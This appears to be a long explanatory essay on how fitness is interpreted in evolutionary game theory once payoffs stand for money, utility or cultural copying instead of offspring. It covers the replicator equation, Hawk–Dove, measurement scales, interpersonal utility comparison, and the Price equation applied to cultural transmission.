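# Fitness in evolutionary game theory when payoffs are not reproductive success

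## Games, payoffs and the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory describes mathematically how the mix of behaviours in a population changes when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain how animals fight, and they measured success by number of offspring. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have since applied the same equations to customs, norms and bargaining habits, which can spread even if everyone has the same number of children.

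The central term of the theory is *fitness*, which in its most general sense means whatever quantity sets the growth rate of a behaviour's share of the population. For an animal, the obvious candidate is reproductive success, the expected number of biological offspring, but there is no such obvious candidate for a bargaining habit. In the original biological model, by contrast, every number stands for something a field worker could in principle count.

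### Payoffs and stable strategies

A game consists of players, their possible strategies, and payoffs. A strategy is a fixed way of behaving, such as fighting until injured, that an individual keeps until something replaces it. A payoff is the number the game assigns to an individual for one interaction, and it depends on both players' strategies. The payoff matrix is a table of these numbers for a two-player game, with a row for each of the individual's own strategies and a column for each of the opponent's.

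The mathematics came from the social sciences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, and players in that tradition reason and have preferences. Its main solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A game may have several such equilibria, and the definition doesn't specify how players would reach any of them.

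Male snakes of many species wrestle each other without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers furiously but hold back when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. Biologists usually explained this restraint by the good of the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked whether it could benefit the individual. They simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings of five strategies. An animal gained 60 points for a win and up to 20 for the time and energy saved in a short contest, and lost 100 for a serious injury and 2 for a scratch. The results implied that a population made up almost entirely of "Hawks", which always fight dangerously, would not last. A Hawk in such a population averaged −19.5 points per contest, while a "Mouse", which runs at the first dangerous move, averaged 19.5.

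What they were looking for was an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy such that, if most of the population adopts it, no rare mutant strategy reproduces better. Maynard Smith had introduced the idea in 1972, and the two authors traced it partly to game theory and partly to earlier biological work on the sex ratio. Write E(J, I) for the expected payoff to an individual playing J against one playing I. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, one of two things holds:

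- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

Either way, I is a best reply to itself, so every ESS is also a Nash equilibrium. The second line deals with a mutant that does exactly as well as the incumbents against incumbents. Such a mutant could become more common by chance until mutants began to meet one another, and then it must do worse against other mutants than the incumbents do. Maynard Smith and Price called their "Retaliator", which fights dangerously only when attacked, an ESS, but it fails this second condition. In their own table, Mouse and Retaliator each score 29.0 against themselves and each other, so by the formal definition later in the same article, Mice could drift in.

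The payoffs in the simulation measured how much a contest contributed to an animal's reproductive success, so they depended on facts about the animals' lives. Payoffs of 60 for a win, 0 for an unhurt retreat and −100 for an injury represent a species whose males get several chances to mate. If a male fights only one battle in his life, retreating harms his reproductive success as much as an injury does, and Maynard Smith and Price noted that Hawk would then be the best strategy. The result therefore depends on the payoffs, but someone who doubts them can check them by observing how often the males mate.

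### From births to the replicator equation

The definition of an ESS describes an equilibrium but not how the frequencies of strategies in a population change over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978) modeled this change in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. They assumed that each individual uses a single strategy all its life and that its offspring use the same strategy. Each line of their short derivation also uses the assumption that payoffs are births.

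Let nᵢ be the number of individuals with strategy i, N the size of the whole population, and xᵢ = nᵢ/N the share of strategy i. Individuals meet at random. Let fᵢ be the expected payoff to strategy i given the current mix, and f̄ the average payoff in the population, found by weighting each fᵢ by its share. Now suppose that type i grows at the rate F₀ + fᵢ per head. The constant F₀ is the base fitness, the rate at which an individual would add to the population if it never played the game at all. Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, splits it into a background birth rate minus a death rate, both the same for everyone. Then

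dnᵢ/dt = (F₀ + fᵢ) nᵢ,

and adding up all the types gives

dN/dt = (F₀ + f̄) N.

The share xᵢ is a quotient, so its growth rate is the growth rate of the top minus that of the bottom:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(F₀ + fᵢ) − (F₀ + f̄)] = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

This is the replicator equation, in which base fitness no longer appears. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the average and shrinks when it is below. A strategy can gain share while its numbers fall, provided the others fall faster. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, because the equation has no term that introduces absent strategies.

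Weibull points out that adding the same constant to every payoff leaves the replicator equation unchanged, and that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes only how fast the population moves along the same path. The relative sizes of the payoff differences still matter. If one strategy beats the average by twice as much as another does, its share must grow at twice the rate per head. This needs no further justification when payoffs count offspring, because the extra offspring are themselves the growth. Taylor and Jonker nevertheless acknowledged that they had assumed a particular way of turning fitness into growth. They chose exponential growth as the simplest, and accepted that other choices might lead to different notions of stability.

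For a species that breeds in separate generations the bookkeeping is different. Let Wᵢ = F₀ + fᵢ be the number of offspring an individual of type i leaves to the next generation, and W̄ the population average. The next generation's share is

xᵢ′ = xᵢWᵢ/W̄,

and the change from one generation to the next is

xᵢ′ − xᵢ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)/(F₀ + f̄).

Base fitness F₀ cancels in the numerator here but remains in the denominator. When F₀ is large, the game accounts for only a small part of an animal's reproduction, and the population changes in small steps.

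Taylor and Jonker proved that, setting aside some degenerate cases, a population near an ESS returns to it under the continuous equation. This can fail in the generation-by-generation version when the steps are large. They gave a three-strategy game of the rock-scissors-paper kind in which the population overshoots the resting point each time and spirals outward. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, treat F₀ as a "background payoff" and note that raising it reduces this overshooting. Some resting points are also stable under the continuous equation without being ESSs, though the two ideas coincide when there are only two strategies.

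### Hawks and Doves

The standard example is a two-strategy simplification of the 1973 model. Two animals contest a resource of value V. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and a Dove retreats from a fight. Two Hawks are equally likely to win the resource or to suffer an injury costing C, so each expects (V − C)/2. A Hawk takes everything from a Dove, and two Doves share. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4, the payoffs to the row player are:

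| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

Neither pure strategy is stable, because a lone Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the Hawks get −1, and a lone Hawk among Doves gets 2 while the Doves get 1. Weibull counts three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one particular player fights and the other yields, and in the third, each player fights with probability one half. The first two require the players to know which of them is which, so only the third is available when all contestants are alike.

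The half-and-half strategy passes the ESS test. Against an opponent who fights half the time, Hawk earns ½(−1) + ½(2) = 0.5 and Dove earns ½(0) + ½(1) = 0.5, so every mutant ties and the second condition applies. Against a mutant that fights with probability m, the half-and-half strategy earns 1.5 − 2m and another such mutant earns 1 − 2m². The difference is 2(m − ½)², which is positive for every m other than one half.

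The replicator equation gives the same answer for a population in which each animal is either a Hawk or a Dove for life. If x is the share of Hawks, a Hawk expects −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x and a Dove expects 1 − x. The equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The share of Hawks rises whenever it is below one half and falls whenever it is above.

With discrete generations, the resting point is the same, but the speed of approach depends on base fitness, F₀. Suppose a quarter of the population are Hawks. Hawks then expect a payoff of 1.25 and Doves 0.75, and the population average is 0.875. If F₀ is 5, the next generation's share of Hawks is 0.25 × 6.25/5.875, or about 0.266. If F₀ is 10, it is 0.25 × 11.25/10.875, or about 0.259. In both cases, change stops when Hawks and Doves leave equally many offspring, which happens when 2 − 3x = 1 − x, so the resting point is one half regardless of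 F₀. Close to one half, the remaining gap shrinks by about one eleventh per generation when F₀ is 5 and by about one twenty-first when it is 10.

In Hawk–Dove every mixed starting point leads to the same equilibrium, but in many games that interest social scientists the outcome depends on where the population starts. Suppose two people each get a payoff of 2 if they both use habit A, 1 if they both use habit B, and 0 if their habits differ. If x is the share of the population using A, the average payoff is 2x for A and 1 − x for B, and the two are equal at x = 1/3. A population that starts above a third ends with everyone using A, and one that starts below a third ends with everyone using B, although A would be better for all of them. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is that outcome's basin of attraction. Here A's basin covers two thirds of the possible starting points and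 B's covers one third. Modellers who report that a custom "usually" evolves often mean that its basin is large.

The stable outcome also depends on which strategies the modeller allows. Weibull modifies Hawk–Dove so that contestants can see who holds which position, such as owner or intruder. A mutant can then fight in the first position and yield in the second. Against the original half-and-half mixture of Hawk and Dove, it earns 0.5, as everyone else does, but two such mutants never injure each other and average 1. The mixture is therefore no longer stable, and the stable outcomes are two conventions about which position yields.

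### From biology back to the social sciences

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Models as products of interdisciplinary exchange*, traces the theory's return to the social sciences. The political scientist Robert Axelrod seems to have been the first to apply the ESS to a game between humans in a social-science journal, in a 1980 study of computer programs playing a repeated game of cooperation. Axelrod kept the biological reading and treated a player's average payoff as proportional to its expected number of offspring. In 1986, the economist Robert Sugden used the ESS to explain how conventions of property and reciprocity could arise without anyone designing them. He rejected the biological reading of payoffs, writing that his notion of utility was "quite different from the Darwinian concept of fitness". Both positions were in print before most economists took up the subject.

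Economists turned to evolutionary game theory because classical game theory required players with implausible reasoning power and often left several Nash equilibria standing. Theorists tried to select the reasonable equilibria by refining the definition of rationality. In a foreword to Weibull's 1995 textbook, the economist Ken Binmore recalls that there were eventually enough definitions to justify almost any equilibrium. Critics later made a similar complaint about evolutionary models. Binmore also observes that insects hardly think at all, yet game theory sometimes predicts what they do. In 1986 Immanuel Bomze had proved that a population state that is stable under the evolutionary dynamics is a Nash equilibrium. Economists could therefore keep the Nash equilibrium and explain it by a long process of selection instead of by the players' reasoning. Larry Samuelson's *Evolutionary Games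 and Equilibrium Selection* followed in 1997. Among philosophers, the best-known work of the period is Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996).

There was less discussion of what the payoffs now measured. Weibull remarks that they are usually profits or utility in economics and expected surviving offspring in biology, yet his textbook derivation of the replicator equation starts from births, and he turns to imitation only later. J. McKenzie Alexander, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), says that in a cultural setting the prize V needs another interpretation that suits the model. The ambiguity was already present in 1978, when Taylor and Jonker wrote that successful strategies might spread because individuals switch to them or because individuals who use them have more young, but worked out only the second case.

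Grüne-Yanoff argues that most economists assumed social processes were similar enough to biological ones and made little effort to find out how strategies pass from person to person. Veit (2023), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Interdisciplinary Integration*, replies that cultural replication means learning or imitation, and that the details of copying are inessential because Darwin's theory explained a great deal before anyone understood heredity. Veit is right that selection does not need genes, but the replicator equation uses the number of offspring, which a pigeon breeder in 1859 could count without knowing how inheritance worked.

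Suppose the Hawks are people, the contests are quarrels over a price, and the payoffs are dollars. With a quarter Hawks in the population, a Hawk makes 1.25 dollars per quarrel on average and a Dove 0.75. These payoffs alone don't determine next year's share of Hawks. Neighbours may notice the extra money and take up hard bargaining, or they may notice the quarrels and be put off. If nobody knows what anybody else earns, the money may have no effect. People who do respond to money may also weigh losses and gains differently. If a lost dollar drives people away from a habit twice as strongly as a gained dollar draws them to it, the −1 in the table has to enter the growth rate as −2. Hawks then grow in proportion to 2 − 4x and Doves in proportion to 1 − x, so the resting point moves from one half to one third, although every dollar payment is unchanged. Hofbauer and Sigmund note in their survey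 that for some models, listing strategies and payoffs is not enough, and the modeller must also state how strategies spread.

A payoff matrix is enough to give Hawks a growth rate when the payoffs are offspring, but when the payoffs are money, the modeller must also specify how money affects behaviour. This leaves open what takes the place of offspring when a custom spreads, and whether the models rule out any outcome if modellers are free to choose the answer.

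## Fitness as an amount of something everyone wants

Wealth is the simplest substitute for offspring as a measure of fitness. A modeller can keep the replicator equation and let the payoffs stand for money, land or food, assuming that people switch from habits that bring in less to habits that bring in more.

The number of children someone has is seldom a workable measure of fitness for human customs, and Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Models of Mechanisms*, gives three reasons. First, animals mostly live at subsistence level, so a lost fight or a missed meal affects how many young they leave. Most people live above that level, and it is much less clear how obeying a norm affects how many children they have. Second, complex behaviour such as norm-following may not be passed on through reproduction. Third, a convention in a small group can arise or change within days, which is too fast for births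 to explain.

Alexander says a good can serve as fitness in a social model if people always want more of it and it makes sense to compare one person's amount with another's. Money, cake and land can all qualify. An observer can measure them without knowing what anyone thinks or feels, and two people with forty acres each have the same amount of land. The view is most convincing where the good itself is used to spread the behaviour. For example, profit plays the same role as births in a biological model if every bakery spends its profits on opening more shops run the same way, because styles of bakery with higher profits per shop then grow by a larger percentage.

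Alexander concludes that these conditions severely limit the problems the theory can address. If the two strategies are bowing and shaking hands, a modeller would naturally write 1 for a matched greeting and 0 for a mismatch, but the 1 is not an amount of anything. The same is true of table manners and the meanings of words. The conditions are also too weak for the replicator equation, because people can want more money without their habits spreading in proportion to the money those habits bring in.

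### Utility as the general measure

Economists use utility to measure how strongly someone prefers any outcome, so it covers greetings as well as land. But reading the payoffs as utility makes the theory refer to preferences again, which the biologist Richard Lewontin had tried to avoid. Grüne-Yanoff recounts that in 1961 Lewontin replaced utility in game theory with a population's probability of survival for that reason.

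Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from choices among gambles. Suppose Ann likes coffee best, then tea, then water. We assign coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0, then offer her a choice between tea for certain and a gamble that yields coffee with probability p and water otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, the utility of tea is 0.7. The method works only if all her choices among gambles are consistent with one another.

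Alexander objects that this theory assumes highly rational individuals, while evolutionary game theory is meant to describe people of limited rationality. A modeller who adopts utility therefore reintroduces the assumption that made classical game theory implausible. Even if consistent choices don't require conscious calculation, something has to make them consistent, and nothing does so in a model where people keep a habit until another replaces it.

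### What kind of number fitness has to be

Ann's 0 and 1 were arbitrary. With water at 20 and coffee at 120, tea would come out at 90, and the three numbers would describe the same preferences. Measurement theorists classify scales by how much freedom of this kind they leave:

- An ordinal scale records only an order, so any change that keeps the order is allowed.
- An interval scale also records how differences compare, but its zero and its unit are arbitrary. Celsius and Fahrenheit are examples, and so is the utility of von Neumann and Morgenstern.
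- A ratio scale has a natural zero, and only the unit is arbitrary, as with length or weight.
- An absolute scale, such as a count of objects, leaves no freedom at all.

A claim is meaningless if its truth depends on an arbitrary choice, such as which temperature scale to use. For example, 30 degrees Fahrenheit is not "twice as hot" as 15, because the ratio changes when the same temperatures are converted to Celsius (about −1 and −9). Huttegger, Rubin and Zollman apply this test to evolutionary models in *Invariance and Symmetry in Evolutionary Dynamics*. They start with a feature that someone wants to report, such as the path a population follows, and ask what kind of scale fitness must be measured on for that feature to be meaningful.

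The answer differs between two forms of the replicator equation. The plain form is dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄). The adjusted form divides the right-hand side by the average,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)/f̄,

and is the continuous counterpart of the rule for separate generations, with base fitness counted as part of f. The table gives the scale that each form requires, for one population and for two populations whose members meet each other.

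| | path and speed | path only |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain, one population** | absolute | interval |
| **Adjusted, one population** | ratio | ratio |
| **Plain, two populations** | absolute | absolute, or one unit shared by both |
| **Adjusted, two populations** | ratio | ratio |

An added constant cancels in the plain form, so an interval scale is enough to determine the path in one population. Huttegger and colleagues use a coordination game to show how the same constant affects the adjusted form. Two people each earn 1 if they choose the same option, A or B, and 0 otherwise. If x is the share using A, the average payoff is x² + (1 − x)², which is 1 when everyone uses the same option and falls to one half when the population is evenly split. Under either form, the option that starts with a majority ends up being used by everyone.

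Subtracting a constant from every payoff doesn't change the movement given by the plain equation. In the adjusted equation, the constant stays in the denominator, and subtracting 0.4 changes only the speed. After subtracting 0.75, the denominator is negative whenever A's share is between about 15 and 85 per cent, so populations in that range reverse direction and move towards an even split. After subtracting 1.25, it is negative everywhere, and every mixed population moves towards the even split, where people fail to coordinate most often. A biologist could never make this change, since no organism leaves a negative number of offspring. The change is legitimate if the payoffs are utilities, so a modeller who reads them that way cannot use the adjusted equation without making the result depend on an arbitrary zero. According to Grüne-Yanoff, Maynard Smith missed this difference and wrongly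 described utility functions as full cardinal measures.

Both equations need more than an ordering of outcomes. In one of the games that Huttegger and colleagues use, A and B each earn 10 against the other and 0 against their own kind, while C earns 7 against A and 2 against B. In an even mixture of A and B, both average 5 and C would average 4.5, so C cannot spread. Raising the 2 to 6 keeps all the payoffs in the game in the same order, but C now averages 6.5 and invades. In a version of rock–paper–scissors where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, changing the payoff for a draw from 0.25 to −0.25 also preserves the order, but the even mixture, which was unstable, now attracts every population containing all three strategies.

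Huttegger and colleagues conclude that the plain equation is reasonably safe in economics, where fitness is usually a standard utility function. They worry more about applications in other fields, where it is often unclear what fitness is. Someone who knows only that people prefer matching greetings to mismatched ones can rank the two outcomes, but writing 1 and 0 in the payoff matrix suggests far more knowledge than that.

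### Two groups with different units

An interval scale suffices for one population only if everyone's payoffs are rescaled in the same way. Payoffs that count offspring or dollars meet this condition. But utility is derived from each person's own choices, and those choices don't establish how one person's unit compares with another's.

Suppose two groups play a coordination game, and each person always meets someone from the other group. A member of group one earns 2 if both people use A and 1 if both use B. A member of group two earns 1 and 2 respectively, and a mismatch gives everyone 0. Let x be the share of group one using A, and y the share of group two. In group one, A earns 2y on average and B earns 1 − y. In group two, A earns x and B earns 2(1 − x). If we multiply all of group one's payoffs by a positive number k, the plain replicator equation becomes

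dx/dt = k x(1 − x)(3y − 1)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(3x − 2).

The multiplier does not change the Nash equilibria. For every k, they are everyone using A, everyone using B, and an unstable mix in which two thirds of group one and one third of group two use A. The multiplier also does not change the preferences of anyone in group one, even among gambles.

The value of k changes where the population ends up. Suppose half of each group starts with A. Group one then moves towards A, its favourite, and group two moves towards B. The outcome depends on which group turns back first. Group two turns back once more than two thirds of group one uses A, and group one turns back once less than a third of group two does. When k is 1, the groups approach these thresholds in step and settle into the unstable balance. When k is above 1, group one reaches two thirds first, so group two turns back and everyone ends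 with A. If k is 2, for example, about 45 per cent of group two still uses A at that point. When k is below 1, group two falls to a third first, so group one turns back and everyone ends with B. If k is one half, only about 55 per cent of group one uses A when this happens.

Huttegger and colleagues give a similar example with a firm deciding whether to enter a market and an incumbent deciding whether to fight. Dividing the would-be entrant's payoffs by ten substantially changes the basins of attraction but not the stability of the resting points. A modeller can therefore still report which customs would last once established, but whether one custom "usually" evolves can depend on how the payoffs are scaled.

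Reading the payoffs as dollars puts both groups' payoffs in the same unit but doesn't entirely remove the problem. If group one is poorer, and its members change their habits twice as fast for the same gain, then k is still 2. The adjusted equation avoids this problem because k appears in both its numerator and its denominator and cancels within each group. But that equation requires a natural zero for each group's payoffs, which utility lacks.

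The starting shares of A determine how precisely the two groups' payoffs must be compared. If each group starts with 60 per cent A, the outcome is all-A unless group one's payoffs are divided by about fifteen or more. If each starts with 52 per cent, dividing those payoffs by about 1.6 is enough to reverse the outcome. Rough comparisons would therefore settle many cases, provided that it makes sense to compare the two groups' utilities.

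### Grüne-Yanoff's dilemma

In 2011 Grüne-Yanoff argued that social scientists who want to treat cultural change as natural selection face a dilemma. If strategies spread because people copy those who do better, modellers have to compare one person's payoff with another's. Suppose Ann's payoff is 3 and Ben's is 5, so Ann may copy Ben. Halving Ben's utility scale doesn't change his preferences, but his payoff becomes 2.5 and he may copy Ann instead. Modellers can either defend comparisons of utility between people or reinterpret copying and selection to avoid them, but Grüne-Yanoff argues that the reinterpreted process is no longer natural selection.

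Economists and philosophers have never agreed on how to compare different people's welfare. Binmore (2009) remarks in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that there are at least as many views on the subject as there are authors who write about it. He opens with Jeremy Bentham's complaint about adding up different people's happiness: "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

A difference in fitness always represents the same kind of thing, a difference in offspring. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, makes this point against writers who treat fitness and utility as nearly identical, such as William Cooper, who described utility as an internal estimate of fitness. Schulz accepts that the two will often rank options in the same order, since animals that want what is good for them tend to leave more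 young. But a difference in utility may represent expected pleasure in one case and a moral commitment in another, and no single unit suits them all. This often doesn't matter to economists, who usually want to know only which option is best. Biologists also want to know how fast a trait will spread, so they need to know how much better it is.

The problem arises even for a single person whose preferences change. Schulz considers someone who wants a new car and then comes to prefer keeping the old one and the savings. We can't use standard utility theory to determine whether this person is more satisfied now than they would have been if they had bought the car before changing their mind, because the old and new preferences have separate scales. Cultural models have the same problem if people who adopt a custom also come to like it.

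One remedy is the 0-to-1 rule, which assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome, 1 to the best, and proportional values to the rest. But under this rule, an option nobody uses can determine which custom prevails. In the two-group game, the rule makes k equal to 1 and leaves the groups in their unstable balance. If group one could also earn 4 from a third arrangement that nobody uses, the rule would give its members one half for all-A and one quarter for all-B. That would make k one half, and the population would end with everyone using B.

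The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested a more ambitious defence, that natural selection has made humans so alike that one person can judge another's satisfaction by imagining their situation. *Intraspecific economics* (Schulz 2025) reconstructs the argument by comparing preferences to livers. Human livers work in much the same way because one way works best and because all humans share recent ancestors. Preferences also affect survival and have a common ancestry, so perhaps everyone's preferences have roughly the same scale.

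Schulz finds this unconvincing. Things that are broadly similar can still differ a lot. Most leaves on a sugar maple are between three and six inches wide, for example, so one typical leaf may be twice as wide as another. Several ways for preferences to work may also be equally good, and if so, selection need not produce the same one everywhere. Most importantly, people learn much of what they want from their culture, and they may also learn how strongly to want it.

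Schulz bases his own, more limited defence on that last possibility. Stories and rituals can teach people what to regard as normal, which corresponds to the zero of a utility scale, and how large a discomfort deserves attention, which corresponds to its unit. In his simulation, ten families settle an area, each with a farming practice and a utility scale chosen at random and numbered up to 100. The family that farms best supplies the founding myth, which teaches both its farming practice and its scale. Families that farm well have more children, and as the children grow up, they move towards the practice and scale taught by the myth. The scale has no effect on survival, but it spreads along with the farming practice. One simulated society ended with scales between 70 and 80 and another with scales between 25 and 35. Schulz concludes that comparisons may sometimes be possible within a culture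 and will be harder between cultures.

Even if Schulz is right, the replicator equation needs a scale that affects how quickly people change their behaviour. He assumes that the scale of people's preferences has little or no effect on what they do, which is why it is so hard to detect. In the two-group game, k matters only because it changes how quickly people switch habits. Two people might get the same satisfaction from a custom, but one might drop it at the first disappointment while the other keeps it for years.

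The alternative is to use a model that doesn't compare payoffs between people. Grüne-Yanoff describes models of "belief learning", in which a person observes what others have been doing, forms an expectation of what they will do next, and chooses the best reply by their own preferences. In the economist Peyton Young's version, each player chooses the best reply to a sample of past play, so nobody needs to know what anyone else's payoff is worth. In the two-group game, multiplying group one's payoffs by ten would make no difference, because A would still be the better choice for its members exactly when more than a third of group two uses it. From an even start, the outcome would depend on which group's members reconsider more often, and an observer could count how often they do.

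The drawback of such models is that better-off individuals no longer pass on their strategies. A habit can spread before anyone has benefited from it, because people work out that it would benefit them. The models also require people to keep the population's behaviour in mind and calculate replies to it, which restores some of the rationality that the evolutionary approach gave up. Grüne-Yanoff warns against assuming that births and learning work alike just because the same equation can describe both. He compares the equation to the duck-rabbit, a drawing that can be seen as either animal.

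Losing natural selection matters only to those who wanted it. Sugden, who had rejected the biological reading, could accept the loss. Potochnik argues in *Modeling Social and Evolutionary Games* that the usual account, in which biologists replaced utility with fitness and deliberation with selection, exaggerates the discontinuity between human behaviour and evolved traits.

Copying may not always require comparisons of utility either. A trader who imitates a richer rival compares two incomes, and Ann can judge how much she would enjoy what Ben has without knowing how much he enjoys it. But if everyone judges by their own tastes, Ben's way of life may attract Ann and repel her neighbour. Its growth rate then depends on who observes it as well as on what Ben earns, so a single payoff for Ben can't determine that rate.

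## Fitness as how readily a behaviour is copied

Some theorists define a behaviour's cultural fitness as how readily people copy it and keep it, regardless of how it affects the number of children they have. A modeller can measure this by counting the people who take up the behaviour and the people who give it up. A count of people has a natural zero and unit, so the modeller doesn't need the comparisons of utility in Grüne-Yanoff's dilemma. The 1 for a matched greeting, which was not an amount of anything, could now stand for extra people who adopt the greeting. But someone would have to find out how many people that is, because the number can't be worked out from the benefit of a matched greeting alone.

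The geneticists Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman gave the idea a mathematical form in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), as did Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). According to *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?* (Ramsey and De Block, 2015), both pairs were responding to the failure of purely genetic accounts of human behaviour. Many people do things that leave them with fewer children or, in the case of celibacy, none. The new theories therefore included two lines of inheritance, one genetic and one cultural.

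### Who learns from whom

Vertical transmission is learning from parents, horizontal transmission is learning from peers, and oblique transmission is learning from other adults, such as teachers and priests. If all learning were vertical, a habit that halved the number of someone's children would also halve the number of people who learn from them, so cultural fitness and reproductive success would mostly agree. The two can differ once people also learn from anyone other than their parents.

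Boyd and Richerson concentrated on biased transmission, in which learners favour some behaviours over others instead of copying at random. They may prefer a behaviour for its content, because it is useful or easy to remember, or because it is common. Suppose 60 per cent of adults bow. If newcomers copied adults at random, 60 per cent of them would bow too, but if they were conformists, 65 per cent might. Bowing would then become more common even though nobody had benefited from it. Under prestige bias, people imitate those of high status and may pick up habits unrelated to that status.

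The two kinds of fitness can differ greatly, as in a celibate priesthood. Imagine a town of 100 adults, 10 of them priests and 90 married laypeople, whose next generation also numbers 100. Each young person takes one adult as a model for how to live. Each priest attracts two followers, and the laypeople share the other 80. Five of the priests' 20 followers later marry, as do all the laypeople's followers. The priests have no children, so their reproductive success is zero, yet the number of priests rises from 10 to 15, all of them children of laypeople.

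### The Price equation

In 1970 the geneticist George Price split the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission. El Mouden, André, Morin and Nettle extended this to culture in 2014, in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*. The equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢdᵢ).

Here zᵢ is the trait of adult i, which might be the length of a word or, in the town, 1 for a priest and 0 for a layperson. The adults' average trait is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in the average from adults to learners. The cultural fitness wᵢ is adult i's influence on all the learners, divided by the average adult's influence. Influence can be fractional. If a child gets a habit seven-tenths from a parent and three-tenths from a teacher, the child adds 0.7 to the parent's influence and 0.3 to the teacher's. The term dᵢ is the average difference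 between adult i's trait and the trait of those who learned from adult i, measured as the learners' value minus the adult's.

Cov is the covariance, the average of the product wᵢzᵢ minus the product of the averages of wᵢ and zᵢ. It is positive when people with more of the trait have more influence. E is the average over all the adults, so the second term measures how far learners systematically depart from their models. Random copying errors that cancel out add nothing to it.

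In the town, the average adult has one follower, so w is 2 for a priest and 80/90 for a layperson. The average of wᵢzᵢ is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and subtracting 0.1, the fraction of adults who are priests, gives a covariance of 0.1. Priests' followers have an average trait of 0.75, so d is −0.25 for priests, and the second term is 0.1 × 2 × (−0.25) = −0.05. The two terms add up to 0.05, which is the actual rise in the share of priests, from 10 to 15 per cent.

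The same sum works if w is the number of children per person. Then w is 0 for priests and 100/90 for laypeople, and d is 0.15 for laypeople because 15 of their 100 children become priests.

| What w counts | Covariance | Transmission | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followers** | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| **Children** | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.05 |

Selection favours celibacy in the top row and opposes it in the bottom row. Both rows are exact because the Price equation is an identity that holds for any population. The equation doesn't determine which kind of descent a modeller should count.

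If d is zero for everyone and the trait is coded 1 or 0, the Price equation reduces to the replicator equation for separate generations. A modeller who then entered 2 as the priests' fitness would predict 20 priests, not 15. Getting 15 would require a fitness of 1.5, which includes the lapses.

Biologists can usually ignore the transmission term. The psychologist Daniel Nettle, one of the four who extended the equation, explains why in his essay *What is cultural evolution like?* (2017). DNA is copied the same way whatever it does, whereas people reshape what they learn to suit their purposes. In transmission-chain experiments, one person learns something, a second learns it from the first, and so on. Each participant has exactly one cultural ancestor and one descendant, so the covariance is zero by design and any change comes from the transmission term. Within about six steps, random material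 turns into regular grammars and rhythms.

The selection and transformation terms can also be hard to separate outside the laboratory. Frequent words tend to be short, perhaps because learners pick the shorter of the forms they hear, which is selection, or because speakers shorten the words they use often, which is transformation. Some cultural change involves no competing variants. Nettle belongs to a cross-country running league whose committee has adjusted the rules for over a century. North-east England has only ever had one such league, so there are no rival rules whose shares a model could track. Nettle concludes that theorists must study how people transmit each kind of behaviour before they can explain its spread, and he doubts that a single theory built on cultural fitness can replace that work.

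### Ramsey and De Block's defence

Others doubt that cultural fitness is a coherent quantity. Ramsey and De Block discuss four objections and, for most of them, add that biologists tolerate the same difficulty.

The psychologist Liane Gabora (2011), in *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution*, argues that fitness requires generations and that culture has none, since an idea that seemed dead can come back into fashion. Ramsey and De Block reply that modellers can measure change between two dates. Biologists already do this for species that breed repeatedly. The reply works, although the choice of dates can affect the ranking. For example, a catchphrase may rank above a proverb over a month but below it over a decade.

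It is also unclear what to count. Ramsey and De Block imagine a T-shirt design that exists as an idea, some drawings, a scan, a warehouse of unsold shirts and the shirts of customers who bought twenty each. Gabora asks whether the fitness of the *Mona Lisa* is the number of prints, of admirers, or of people who have tried to smile like her. Ramsey and De Block count each person who adopts a variant once, however many copies that person owns, just as botanists count foxglove plants with white flowers rather than the flowers themselves. This suits game models, where a strategy's share is the share of individuals who use it. It leaves open what counts as adopting the *Mona Lisa*, but a modeller who starts from a list of strategies has already decided what counts as adopting each one.

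The other two objections come from Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson, who pointed out in 2009 that people can relearn the same thing many times. A behaviour's success then depends on how likely people are to adopt it when they encounter it and how likely they are to keep it. Ramsey and De Block call these transmissibility and stickiness, and there is no fixed formula for combining them.

Suppose each person hears one joke a week, equally likely to be a catchy one or a memorable one. Someone who knows neither picks up the catchy joke with probability 0.8 on hearing it, and the memorable one with probability 0.2. People who tell the catchy joke switch to the memorable one with probability 0.2 when they hear it, and nobody gives up the memorable one. After one week, 40 per cent of people tell the catchy joke and 10 per cent the memorable one. The figures are about 60 and 27 per cent after three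 weeks, and about 35 and 65 per cent after ten. Ramsey and De Block conclude that cultural fitness must include stickiness, and criticise definitions that mention only the chance of imitation.

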